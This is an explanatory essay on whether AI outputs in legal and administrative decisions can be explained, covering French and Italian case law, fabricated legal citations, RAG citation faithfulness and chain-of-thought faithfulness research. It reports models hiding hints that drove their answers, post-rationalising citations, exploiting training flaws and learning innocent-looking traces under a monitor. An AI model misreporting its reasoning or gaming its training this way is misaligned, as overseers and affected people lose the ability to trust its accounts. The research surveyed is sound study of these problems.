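French law lets authorities make some individual decisions by algorithm alone. When Parliament widened this power in 2018, senators objected that self-learning algorithms would set the rules in place of the authority. The Constitutional Council, which reviews whether statutes are constitutional, upheld the provision on strict conditions in decision 2018-765 DC. The authority must disclose in each automated decision that an algorithm produced it, and must describe the algorithm's main features on request. If the person affected appeals to the authority, it must decide again without relying solely on the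 algorithm.

The authority must also control the algorithm and its development well enough to explain, in detail and intelligibly, how it treated the person concerned. The Council concluded from this that no individual decision may rest solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval.

This prohibition does not obviously cover a language model, because the model's parameters stay fixed while it answers. The rules could still change without the authority's approval if the supplier replaced the model with a new version. The duty to explain is a bigger obstacle to using a language model. The Council assumed that the authority had defined the rules and criteria in advance, but a prompt defines only some of what determines a model's answer. The rest comes from training.

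After a school reform in 2015, Italy's education ministry used an algorithm to assign teachers to posts across the country. Some teachers complained that it had sent them to distant provinces without regard to their preferences, and nobody could tell them why. In decision no. 2270 of April 2019, the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, held that the inability to understand how the algorithm had assigned the posts was enough by itself to make the procedure defective.

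The court required algorithms to be "knowable". The authority must disclose who built the algorithm, how they built it, its priorities and the data selected as relevant. It must also translate the technical formula into the legal rule behind it, so that citizens and judges can read it. In December 2019, in decisions nos. 8472 to 8474, the court accepted algorithms for discretionary decisions too, but required that a human be able to check and correct the result and that the algorithm not discriminate.

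The French rule mainly restricts which systems an authority may use, while the Italian rule mainly governs what it must reveal about them. In France, an authority may not let an algorithm decide alone if disclosing how it works would reveal certain protected secrets, such as those concerning public security. The Italian court held that companies supplying software for the exercise of public power accept the transparency that comes with it, and so cannot rely on confidentiality. Both positions on secrecy are firmer than the case-by-case weighing in *Dun & Bradstreet*.

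The Italian court's translation requirement suits conventional software, where a programmer can identify the instruction that ranks one teacher above another and the legal rule it implements. A language model contains no such instruction. The court wanted the rule that had actually assigned the posts. A model's reasoning trace may read like a legal rule applied to the facts, so an authority could easily present it as the required translation, even though there is no guarantee that the model used that rule to decide.

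### Judicial AI in the EU, Brazil and China

Rights that apply only to fully automated decisions are of little use against courts, because a judge normally signs the judgment. *Comparing the Right to an Explanation of Judicial AI by Function* examines how the EU, Brazil and China would require courts to explain their AI systems under due process standards, data protection law and AI regulation. It argues that the right to an explanation should depend on what the system does. Software that transcribes a hearing needs less explanation than software that proposes a criminal sentence.

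Due process gives litigants in all three jurisdictions broad grounds to demand an explanation, but does not specify what the explanation must contain. The data protection and AI rules are more explicit, yet they often leave out functions that strongly influence the outcome and give little guidance on what makes an explanation adequate.

Article 20 of Brazil's data protection law lets people request a review of decisions based solely on automated processing, and clear information about the criteria and procedures, subject to trade secrets. That wording does not cover a judge who reads a model's draft and adopts it, much as under Article 22 of the GDPR. Article 24 of China's Personal Information Protection Law gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions that have a major influence on their interests. But China's Supreme People's Court said in 2022 that AI may only assist judges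 and that its results are for reference, so a court can still say that the judge made the decision.

To ask for an explanation, a litigant also has to know that the court used AI. Under Resolution 615 of 2025 from Brazil's National Council of Justice, which oversees the courts, judges who use generative AI to help draft a ruling may choose whether to say so in the text. The court's internal system must record the use, but the losing party could read the whole judgment without learning about it.

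## Do an AI's citations show what its answer rests on?

People may never learn that a court or authority used AI in their case, but they can look up the sources that the decision cites. Suppose a model's draft to the Danish parent says that a raised risk of infection does not make an illness "serious", and cites decision C-25-02. That citation raises four separate questions:

- Does the source exist? Ankestyrelsen must really have issued a decision with that number.
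- Does it say what the draft claims? The premature baby in C-25-02 had no established serious illness, so the decision says little about a child with a diagnosis.
- Is it valid, and does it have authority in this case? The board may have changed its practice since.
- Did the model's sentence depend on it? The model may have written the sentence from memory and picked the decision because it seemed to fit.

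A lawyer with a good library can establish whether a cited source exists, what it says and what authority it has without knowing anything about the model, but finding out whether the model's sentence depended on that source requires an experiment.

### How a system attaches sources

In retrieval-augmented generation, a program splits the documents into passages, such as pages or paragraphs, and typically converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts the question in the same way and selects the few passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. It then labels these passages and adds them to the model's input, with instructions to answer from them and to end each sentence with the label of the passage that supports it.

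The model generates the label as text, like the sentence before it, and this procedure doesn't force it to take the sentence from the passage it cites. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call answering from memory and then citing a passage that agrees "post-rationalisation". They consider citations unfaithful by design if the system searches for sources only after drafting the answer, because those sources cannot have shaped it. If the model cites as it writes, the citation may or may not be faithful.

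### Invented sources

In June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca*. Their brief cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the court questioned the decisions, the lawyers filed supposed copies, which ChatGPT had also written. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* records this and later cases in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material.

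Charlotin's hallucination database contained 2,334 cases when Robert (2026) interviewed him in November 2026 for *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. The quarterly count fell that year from 462 to 435 and then 376, with 117 cases in the fourth quarter by the time of the interview. Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools for the decline, and does not think there are that many cases overall. Some of the latest drop may disappear as he finds more decisions. The database also omits fake citations that no court noticed. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that most of the decisions involve people without a lawyer.

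These counts of court cases do not show how often a model invents a source. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) tested eight models that ChatGPT offered free between 2023 and 2025. They gave each model the same 92 requests for legal documents and checked more than 8,000 citations in total. They counted a citation as invented if the case did not exist or its name did not match its reference. The rate fell from around 25% for the early GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. The newer models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones, which take longer to check. The fall in court cases suggests that later models may do better.

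A tool that checks citations against a database will report a real statute article as invented if the database lacks it. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) therefore argues that reported error rates depend on how complete the database is.

### Real sources that do not support the claim

In January 2026 the defendants in a Delaware case, *Leiske v. Kidd*, told the court that the plaintiffs' brief contained fabricated quotations. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted revising the brief with AI without checking the citations, and filed a corrected version. According to Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (2026), the correction removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. The output of specialised legal tools also needs checking. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) mentions an October 2026 federal case in which a person who wrote several filings admitted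 taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

The best-known error rates for legal research tools with retrieval are now out of date. An evaluation published in 2025 found that these tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, a figure that UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still quotes. The evaluation counted wrong answers and answers that misused a real source as well as fabricated citations, though *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* presents the figure as a rate of fabricated citations. In October 2025, four AI products, including ChatGPT, scored higher than a group of lawyers on 200 American research questions, according to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). The test, Vals AI's *VLAIR*, scored the support for an answer separately from its accuracy. It did not cover drafting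 pleadings or formatting citations.

Models can also check citations. Liu and colleagues took 1,000 excerpts from real appeal briefs, planted errors in half of them, and added 300 model-written case summaries. GPT-5, with access to legal databases, caught 84% of the errors. It found 83% of the misdescribed cases but only 53% of the wrong page references, partly because page numbers were hard to obtain. Its combined score for catching errors and avoiding false alarms was 55%, which implies that more than half of its warnings were wrong. A court clerk could use it to decide which citations to check first, but could not reject a brief based on its warnings alone.

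Page references matter because a citation to a whole document can leave the reader to search for the supporting passage. In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026), models reliably picked the right documents but were much worse at finding the exact passage supporting a claim. In a 29-page judgment like *Flannery*, that passage may be a single sentence.

### Valid law, binding precedent and the agency's record

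Someone who has lost a federal case against the US Department of Veterans Affairs asks a chatbot whether they have 30 days to appeal. The chatbot says yes and cites a real rule that sets a 30-day limit for civil appeals, but another part of the same rule allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, use this example to argue that a real source on the right topic may still not justify the answer. This mistake would only make the user hurry, but a user told 60 days when the limit is 30 could miss the deadline and lose the chance to appeal.

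Readers must check different things for different kinds of source, so the checks depend partly on the legal tradition. For a code article, the main thing to check is usually which version was in force when the events took place. Linna and Linna (2025), in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, add that transitional provisions can delay a new version, and that a higher norm or a more specific statute may displace the article. Brazil's constitution, for example, has listed housing as a social right only since 2000. De Martim (2026), in *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity*, imagines a user asking whether the right to housing existed in 1999. A system that retrieves the current article may wrongly answer yes, with a citation that looks perfect. Searching by similarity does little to prevent this, because the old and new versions share most of their words.

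A precedent's authority can change even though its text doesn't. A common law judge has to know whether the decision binds her court, whether a higher court has overruled it, and whether the cited sentence is part of the ratio. Linna and Linna point out that the answers vary by country, since some supreme courts are bound by their own decisions and others are not. In continental systems, a consistent line of decisions carries persuasive weight, so citing a single decision gives less support.

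A document in an agency's file usually has no legal force. The doctor's letter matters because it is evidence about this child and the municipality had it when making the decision. Where courts look only at the administrative record, as in the United States, a medical study that a model finds after the decision normally cannot support it, even if the study is relevant. If the model retrieved the study before the decision and the official relied on it, the study arguably belongs in the record, and the agency needs to have kept a copy.

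De Martim derives a stricter demand from the duty to give reasons. He argues that a legal retrieval system should return each provision with the chain of official acts that gives it force on the relevant date, or state that it cannot. His example is the presumption of innocence in Brazil's constitution, whose wording has not changed since 1988. A 1991 ruling held that it did not prevent imprisonment after a conviction at second instance. A 2009 ruling required a final judgment first, a 2016 ruling reversed that, and rulings in 2019 restored the 2009 position. A judge could not tell from an accurate citation to the article alone whether a convicted person must go to prison now.

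De Martim's "causal traceability" requirement concerns the acts that made a norm valid, not what made the model write a sentence, so it belongs to the legal explanation of a decision. A German judge's short summary of reasons need not list those acts, but someone checking an AI draft often needs them because the draft may rest on a superseded text. De Martim proposes that fixed rules select the right version from a dated record of official acts, while a language model could still interpret the question and write the answer. The reader could then check the norm's validity without trusting the model. The system would still have to leave it to a lawyer to decide whether a later statute repeals an earlier one by implication.

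De Martim also thinks that retrieval has changed the typical error from an invented source to a real source that is outdated, incomplete or ungrounded. This is plausible, but he supports it with argument and examples rather than a comparison of systems.

### Whether the answer depended on the source

Wallat and colleagues tested a model's citations by planting words from its answer in a passage it had not cited. They reported that up to 57% of citations were post-rationalised, but tested one older model and did not measure how often it would have cited the altered passage anyway. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with that control. In one trial, a small Qwen model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then copied four words of this answer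 into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article on Ledger was still available.

The citation moved in this way for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set based on other web pages. Three versions of the model with extra training that rewarded correct answers did no better. The experiment shows that a few matching words can attract a citation, but the answer may not have come from memory, because the model could have used the article on Ledger and then cited the wrong source.

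Abbas and colleagues tested whether models drew their answers from the retrieved passages or from memory. They took a value, usually a date, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, and asked the question again. If the model gave the false value, it had used the passages, and if it repeated the original value, it had answered from memory. Six models answered from memory for 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims that the test could classify. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of the claims answered from memory still carried a citation.

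The rate depended on how far the researchers moved the date. For the largest model, with 14 billion parameters, it was 8.5% for changes of two to five years and 17.6% for changes of more than a century. In about a quarter of its records, this model reported the false date but objected that the source seemed wrong, which a lawyer would welcome. The researchers tested only small open models, mostly on factual questions about dates, so the percentages may not apply to the commercial systems that lawyers use.

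They also tried to detect answers from memory with a program that judges whether a passage supports a claim, but it did no better than chance. They blame the method itself, since a model answering from memory picks a source that agrees with its answer. Their experiment shows this less clearly than they suggest, because the altered passages contradicted the answers from memory, and a good checker should have detected that. But their point holds in ordinary use, because when the source and the model's memory agree, even a perfect check of support cannot show which one produced the sentence.

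*ProvenAI* (2026) removes the source and checks whether the answer changes. This test can also mislead. If another passage or the model's memory supplies the same fact, the answer stays the same even though the model had used the source. *How Do LLMs Cite?* instead looks for the components that drive citation, which requires access to the model's internals.

Whether an AI's answer depended on the decision it cites matters little to a judge who checks that decision herself. It matters more when people treat citations as a record of what the model considered. The parent who sees the doctor's letter cited in the refusal she received may assume that its contents affected the result, but the citation alone does not show this.

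### An assistant for default judgments

Stanford researchers have built a tool that helps readers check citations. It is meant for default judgments, which courts grant when a defendant does not respond. In California, defendants respond in fewer than 9% of debt collection cases, so court staff often have to find mistakes without the defendant's help. They have a few minutes per case to check about a dozen legal requirements in files that average 55 pages. In *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues audited 100 cases in which a California court had granted judgment. They found that 37 needed corrections before judgment, four justified only a smaller sum, and four should not have led to a default judgment.

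Their Default Assistant works through the requirements one at a time:

1. It retrieves four or ten pages from the file.
2. A language model, GPT-4.1, extracts the quotations and tables that bear on the requirement.
3. An ordinary program looks for each extract in the original file, replaces it with the exact text found there, and discards any it cannot find.
4. The model receives the remaining extracts and writes "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", with an explanation that cites them.

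Staff can click on a citation to see the page it came from. If the assistant says the debtor last paid in March 2021, staff can read the date in the creditor's records and work out whether the four-year time limit had expired, without knowing how the model reached its recommendation. The program in the third step ensures that the quotation is in the file. The researchers took the requirements from California's Civil Code and court procedure in advance, so the model does not choose the law. Selecting the quotations first makes the recommendation more likely to depend on them, but the researchers did not test this.

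They tested the assistant with 66 law students, who had up to ten minutes for each case. Students with the assistant were 5.6% more accurate and 25.9% faster than those without it. On the date of last payment and the time limit, accuracy rose from 78% to 88%. But students with the assistant caught 16 of the 24 defects in debtors' addresses, while those without it caught 18, a difference too small to mean much. The study lasted only four hours, so it could not show whether staff would stop opening the citations after months of use. The researchers plan a year-long study at the court before deploying the assistant permanently.

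Quotations are also better at showing what a file contains than what it lacks. If the assistant wrongly reports that a sworn declaration is missing, the reviewer has no passage to click on and has to search the file. The reviewer also has to search the file to discover that the assistant quoted one payment record but overlooked another with a different date.

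## Does a reasoning trace show what produced the answer?

A reasoning trace seems to be better evidence of what affected a decision than citations are. If the colleague's note, "probably a refusal", had changed the result in the parent's case, a reader might expect to find it in the trace. Researchers test this by adding a similar remark to a prompt and checking whether it appears in the trace. They also shorten or alter traces to see whether the answer changes.

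### The hint test

Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that a model's written reasoning can leave out what drove its answer. Their experiment, described in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), used multiple-choice prompts in which the correct option always came in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that position for the next question too, and accuracy on a set of tasks fell by as much as 36%. The models' explanations never mentioned the position, and when the chosen option was wrong, they gave detailed arguments for it.

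In 2025 Chen and colleagues put explicit hints, such as an expert's opinion or a leaked answer key, into prompts for two models that reason before answering. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 only about 39%.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, applied the same design to 12 open-weight models, a term for models whose parameters are public. The test has four steps:

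1. The model answers a question with four options and no hint.
2. It answers the same question with a hint that points to a wrong option.
3. Young keeps the case only if the model switched from another option to the hinted one.
4. A classifier, in the main analysis another language model, reads the trace and decides whether it acknowledges the hint.

The acknowledgement rate is the share of the kept cases in which the classifier says yes.

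Young used 498 questions, 300 from the general knowledge exam MMLU and 198 from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Six kinds of hint each pointed to one answer option. The prompt could say that a Stanford professor favoured the option, that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation, or that the automatic grader expected it. It could also contain a tag marking the option as the answer key, or say that the answer came from unauthorised access to the key. For the sixth, Young moved the hinted option to position A. The main rates exclude these cases because the prompt contains no added text for a trace to mention.

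The five written hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the classifier, Claude Sonnet 4, found an acknowledgement of the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained almost none of this variation. QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B both have 32 billion parameters, but their rates were 56.3% and 81.0%. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, almost twice the figure Chen and colleagues reported for it. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, the provider may have updated the model, and the classifier used a broader definition of acknowledgement.

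Young also searched the traces and the final answers separately for words such as "professor" and "unauthorized". About 87.5% of the traces contained such a word, but only 28.6% of the answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. A follow-up, Young's *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), sorted 10,506 cases by where the hint words appeared:

| Where the hint words appeared | Share of cases |
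|---|---|
| Trace only | 55.4% |
| Trace and answer | 32.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

In *Lie to Me*, Young interprets the gap as a sign that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in their answers. A simpler explanation is that the prompt told the model to select exactly one answer, and a short answer leaves out most of what the trace contains, whether or not it concerns the hint. The word lists are also crude. The list for the earlier-conversation hint includes "consistent", which a trace could use about anything, and a paraphrase might contain none of the listed words. Still, the gap is large enough to show that someone who reads only the answer will miss most mentions of the hint. The letter to the parent is likewise an answer, separate from the trace.

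All of Young's hints pointed to wrong options, whereas a remark in a real file may well point to the right result. *Lie to Me* mentions an experiment by Cornish and Rogers with DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles, in which the model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. If this holds more widely, tests with misleading hints overstate how often traces mention outside influences.

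### How the classifier changes the result

Suppose a trace contains the sentence "The professor favours C, but let me work it out", and then reaches C by a faulty calculation. It mentions the hint but does not give it as a reason. A classifier that detects mentions will count this as an acknowledgement, while one that tests whether the stated reasoning depends on the hint may not.

Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, ran three classifiers on the same 10,276 cases. A set of 38 search patterns found acknowledgements in 74.4% of them. When a panel of three language models also judged the cases that the patterns had missed, the rate rose to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, which judged every case by whether the hint served as a reason, gave the 69.7% in the main results. The gap between the last two methods depended heavily on the kind of hint:

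| What the hint said | Patterns plus panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor favours this option | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| A tag marks this option as the answer key | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| The answer comes from unauthorised access to the key | 88.4% | 79.4% |

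For the professor hint, 883 traces passed under the combined method and failed under Claude, while only two did the reverse. The two methods agreed barely more often than expected by chance. The choice of classifier also changed the models' ranking. Qwen3.5-27B came first under the combined method and seventh under Claude, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third.

Young does not say which classifier is right and did not check them against human-labelled cases. A vendor could therefore advertise 98.9% for Qwen3.5-27B while a critic cited 68.3%, and both would be accurately reporting results for the same traces. A buyer can learn little from either number without knowing what the classifier counted as an acknowledgement.

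### Influences that pass through the trace

The hint test counts every omission as a failure. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that this confuses incomplete traces with unfaithful ones. Suppose the colleague's note leads the model to write that the child's symptoms are mild, and the model then refuses the benefit for that reason. The trace fails the hint test because it never mentions the note, but the written steps did lead to the refusal.

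They found that many of the traces that failed the hint test, more than half in some models, counted as faithful by other measures. Letting models generate more text raised the rate of mentions to as much as 90% in some settings. They also used causal mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an influence passes through an intermediate stage, and found that hints could change the answer through the trace without appearing in it. They conclude that a missing mention does not prove a trace unfaithful, but they do not claim that all traces are faithful. The omission would still matter just as much to the parent, who would read about mild symptoms and never learn of the note.

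Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, describe the possibilities as paths. Information can travel from the prompt to the trace and from there to the answer, written P → C → A, with C for chain of thought. It can also go straight from the prompt to the answer, P → A. The direct path exists because the model still has the whole prompt as input when it generates the answer. They require three properties of a faithful trace:

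- **Sufficiency:** someone who has only the trace can predict the answer. In symbols, the remaining uncertainty H(A | C) is low.
- **Completeness:** for someone who has the trace, the prompt adds almost nothing to the prediction, so I(P; A | C) ≈ 0.
- **Necessity:** changing the trace changes the answer.

A long trace about mild symptoms would be sufficient, because anyone could predict a refusal from it. It would not be necessary if the model would have refused without it. The trace shaped by the colleague's note might even count as complete under this definition, because it passes on the note's whole effect without naming the note. Zaman and Srivastava use the word differently and would call the same trace incomplete.

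Measures of necessity can conflict. Jia and colleagues compared two models on questions that included hints. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and a version of DeepSeek-R1 in 54.3%, but the DeepSeek model scored higher on one of their measures of necessity, which is based on blocking the answer's access to the trace.

### Cutting a trace short and inserting errors

The simplest experiment on a reasoning trace is to cut it short. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) took traces that averaged four sentences, cut them off after each sentence, and asked the model for its answer at every stage. If the model gives the same answer with no trace as with the full trace, the written reasoning did not change the outcome. The trace changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions and more than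 60% of the time on algebra problems.

*LIFT* (2025) expresses the same test as a formula. For step i of a trace r, with question q and answer a, the score is

log p(a | q, r) − log p(a | q, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁).

The first term uses the probability of the answer given the full trace, and the second uses its probability when step i and everything after it are removed. Suppose the full trace gives "refuse" a probability of 90%. If cutting the trace from the fifth step onwards lowers that to 88%, the score is about 0.02, and those steps hardly affected the answer. If it lowers it to 30%, the score is about 1.1.

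Lanham and colleagues also inserted mistakes into reasoning traces. In one algebra problem, 30% of a fictional population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so the correct answer is 7.2%. The researchers changed 24% to 20% in the trace and let the model continue. It calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%, so the written steps affected this answer.

A trace can affect the answer without improving it. On a set of logic questions, the model scored 42% without a trace and 43% with one, yet its answers depended on the trace more than they did on any other task except algebra. Lanham and colleagues also caution that if a model would give the same answer without its trace, the trace might still correctly describe why the model gave that answer, though there is less reason to trust the trace.

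Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, changed one step in a trace that had led to a correct answer, deleted everything after it, and made the model continue. The model could ignore the error, correct it openly, or follow it to a wrong answer. With Google's Gemma-2-9B, the share of wrong answers rose with the difficulty of the task:

| Task | Accuracy without interference | Wrong answers after an inserted error |
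|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Harder reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The inserted errors were changed numbers and operations in the school mathematics but false statements in the other tasks, so the table mixes differences between tasks with differences between types of error. Jia and Mu therefore ran another comparison using only numerical errors. These led to wrong answers 64.5% of the time on a harder arithmetic task, 16 times the rate for school mathematics.

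There is fairly strong evidence that traces matter more when a task is harder for the particular model doing it. A small model that cannot work out the answer any other way has to rely on what it has written. Lanham and colleagues found that larger, more capable models depended less on their traces for most of the tasks studied. A later model may therefore be able to answer a legal question without the long trace needed today, but it could still write one.

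Jia and Mu conclude that a trace carries no signal for monitors on easy tasks, because the model's answer doesn't depend on what it has written, and that on hard tasks an error spreads before a monitor can step in. The claim about easy tasks is too strong. A trace that doesn't affect the answer can still mention the colleague's note, and a caseworker would want to know about it.

All these experiments share a weakness because they use cut or corrupted traces that the model would rarely have produced by itself. Barez and colleagues point out that the answer may change because the input is strange, even if the altered step played no part in the original answer.

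### Reasoning that continues after the answer is settled

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for the point in a reasoning trace where the final answer becomes predictable. They used three methods on DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They stopped the trace early and forced the model to answer. They trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts the final answer from the numbers inside the model. They also had another language model read the partial trace and report which answer, if any, the trace had reached.

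On MMLU questions, which mostly require recall, the probe and the forced answers predicted the final answer well from the beginning, while the model that read the text could predict it only much later. Boppana and colleagues call the reasoning in between "performative", because it reads like deliberation although the final answer is already predictable. On the harder GPQA questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together as the trace went on.

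The researchers measured the contrast by comparing how fast the predictions improved. A score near zero means that the text revealed the answer about as fast as the probe could detect it. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA. GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.435 and 0.227, so its text lagged behind the probe even on hard questions. Ending the reasoning as soon as the probe's confidence was high cut up to 80% of the text on MMLU and 30% on GPQA, with similar accuracy.

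Some of the apparent deliberation was real. Backtracking and expressions of sudden insight occurred almost only in responses where the probe also recorded large shifts. But results were inconsistent on whether these passages and the shifts came at the same point. If a trace about the sick child switches from a grant to a refusal, the switch suggests that the outcome was open at some stage, but the outcome may have changed before or after the sentence where the switch appears.

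### Which steps changed the outcome

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measure individual steps without altering them. They take the trace up to a certain point, let the model continue from there 50 times, and count how often it arrives at the answer it originally gave. They then do the same with the next step included. The difference is the step's advantage, a term from reinforcement learning:

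A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here s is the prompt and the trace so far, and a is the next step. V(s) is the chance of reaching the original answer from s, and Q(s, a) is that chance after the model writes step a.

One example is a competition geometry problem. Late in a long trace, the model wrote that it might have set up the problem incorrectly and should check again. This had no effect on the chance of reaching the final answer. Some 85 steps later, it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. That check uncovered a wrong sign and raised the chance from about 52% to about 94%, so the step's advantage was 0.94 − 0.52 = 0.42. About 26 of the 50 continuations from before the step reached the answer, compared with about 47 of the 50 from after it.

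Du and colleagues say that the two checks look equally important on the page. A careful reader might disagree, because only the second refers to a particular point. Their wider experiment is better evidence. They asked four language models to pick out the steps that had changed the chance of the answer by more than ten percentage points. Such steps made up about 2% of all steps in the traces used for this test. The best of the four models scored one-ninth of the limit set by measurement noise. Models trained specifically for the task reached about half of that limit when the final answer was wrong, but only 10% to 20% of it when the answer was right. The text of a successful trace therefore contained few usable signs of which steps had mattered.

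The results about difficulty also agree with those of the other experiments. Traces for the hardest competition problems almost always contained at least one step that changed the odds, while traces for school mathematics contained one less often.

A step with zero advantage can still be logically essential. In the dispute over the printing machine, the model might write "the machine prints 450 pages and the contract promised 500" in all 50 continuations. Adding the sentence would then not change the chance of the final answer, even though the judgment depends on it. Advantage shows where the outcome was still uncertain and which steps settled it. A lawyer who wants to know which findings support the result needs a different test.

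### Do traces explain?

Barez and colleagues argue that a reasoning trace is not an adequate explanation unless someone has verified it by other means. They set four conditions for a faithful trace. Each step must be relevant, meaning that changing it would affect the conclusion. The conclusion must depend on the steps and not on an unstated motive. The trace must disclose all critical causes, though not every internal calculation. The reasoning must also be sound by the standards of the field, such as logic or law.

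They say soundness is not strictly required, since a model can reason badly and report this accurately, but then list it among conditions that are jointly necessary. The first position is better. A trace that read "my colleague expects a refusal, so I refuse" would be terrible legal reasoning but could be a perfectly faithful account of how the model reached its answer.

An attentive reader can catch some failures from the trace alone, such as when it calculates one side of a triangle as 16 and later uses the correct value of 13 without comment. But if the model took a shortcut while writing out a coherent textbook method, as Claude did when it added 36 and 59, only examining its internal calculations would reveal the shortcut.

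Barez and colleagues also had GPT-4o sort 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought and found that 21.7% relied on traces as an account of what happens inside the model. This was true of 14 of the 35 papers in medicine and 3 of the 13 in law and finance, though 13 papers are too few to support a percentage.

The evaluation group METR defends traces in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It thinks of a trace more as a scratchpad for tasks that need planning or memory for intermediate results than as the model's account of itself. METR asks whether a trace contains enough for developers to monitor their models, not whether it contains everything that influenced the answer. Its experiments suggest that traces might contain enough.

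This argument is strongest when a model cannot do something without writing it down. A plan to cheat on a long programming task takes many steps, some of which will probably be visible in the trace. Barez and colleagues accept that traces are useful for monitoring, and cite work in which traces revealed that models were exploiting flaws in their training tasks. They add that when such a monitor was used in training, models learned to produce innocent-looking traces while still exploiting the flaws.

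METR and Barez et al. disagree less than their titles suggest, because a reasoning trace can be good enough to catch some misconduct and still explain a particular answer poorly. METR's argument is mostly weak for benefit decisions, because a three-word note or the order of the documents can sway a model without any planning, and so without the model having to write anything about it.

Critics often object that people rationalise too. Barez and colleagues reply that people's accounts can be cross-examined against documents and other evidence, and that people are not normally trained in ways that make their stated reasons differ from their real ones. They add that researchers can inspect a model's calculations, whereas nobody may freely inspect a person's thoughts. This last reply is sound in principle, but inspection is expensive, scales poorly to the largest models, and requires access that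 a court or municipality seldom has.

### From test questions to legal decisions

Most of this evidence comes from mathematics and multiple-choice questions, which researchers like because they can see at once whether an answer has changed. A grant or a refusal is just as easy to compare, so the hint test could work on benefit decisions. It is much harder to tell whether two legal drafts with the same outcome rest on different grounds.

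A few of the tests come closer to legal work. The logic questions, where answers depended so much on the trace, came from China's national civil service exam. Du and colleagues used 100 accounts of everyday conflicts in which most readers thought the writer was in the wrong, and added a cue that the writer was not. The cue raised the share of cases in which a small Qwen model sided with the writer from 37% to 95%. The share of traces with at least one step that changed the odds of the answer fell from 58% to 15%. With the cue, the answer was usually settled before the reasoning began, and even a step that mentioned the cue typically made no difference. A trace can thus disclose an influence and still have little effect on the result. These numbers come from one very small model judging private quarrels and should not be applied to a court's system, but the task resembles adjudication more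 than geometry does.

The published rates also describe models, not individual decisions. Suppose a colleague's note changes the outcome in 300 of 1,000 files, and the traces mention the note in 70% of those 300. That leaves 90 files in which the note changed the outcome but the trace omits it. Someone who reads a trace that doesn't mention the note cannot tell from the trace whether the file is one of those 90.

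A tester can measure advantage on a single trace, but a trace of 300 steps would need about 15,000 continuations, and traces from reasoning models can run to more than 1,000 steps. The tester must also have the raw trace and be able to restart the model from any point in it.

### What users see instead of the trace

Users of many commercial models cannot meet that last condition. AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026) says that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Chen and colleagues tested, returned its full reasoning, while the Claude 4 models return a summary. An outside researcher who repeated the hint test on a current Claude model through the ordinary interface would be testing the summary. This is one reason so much recent evidence comes from open-weight models.

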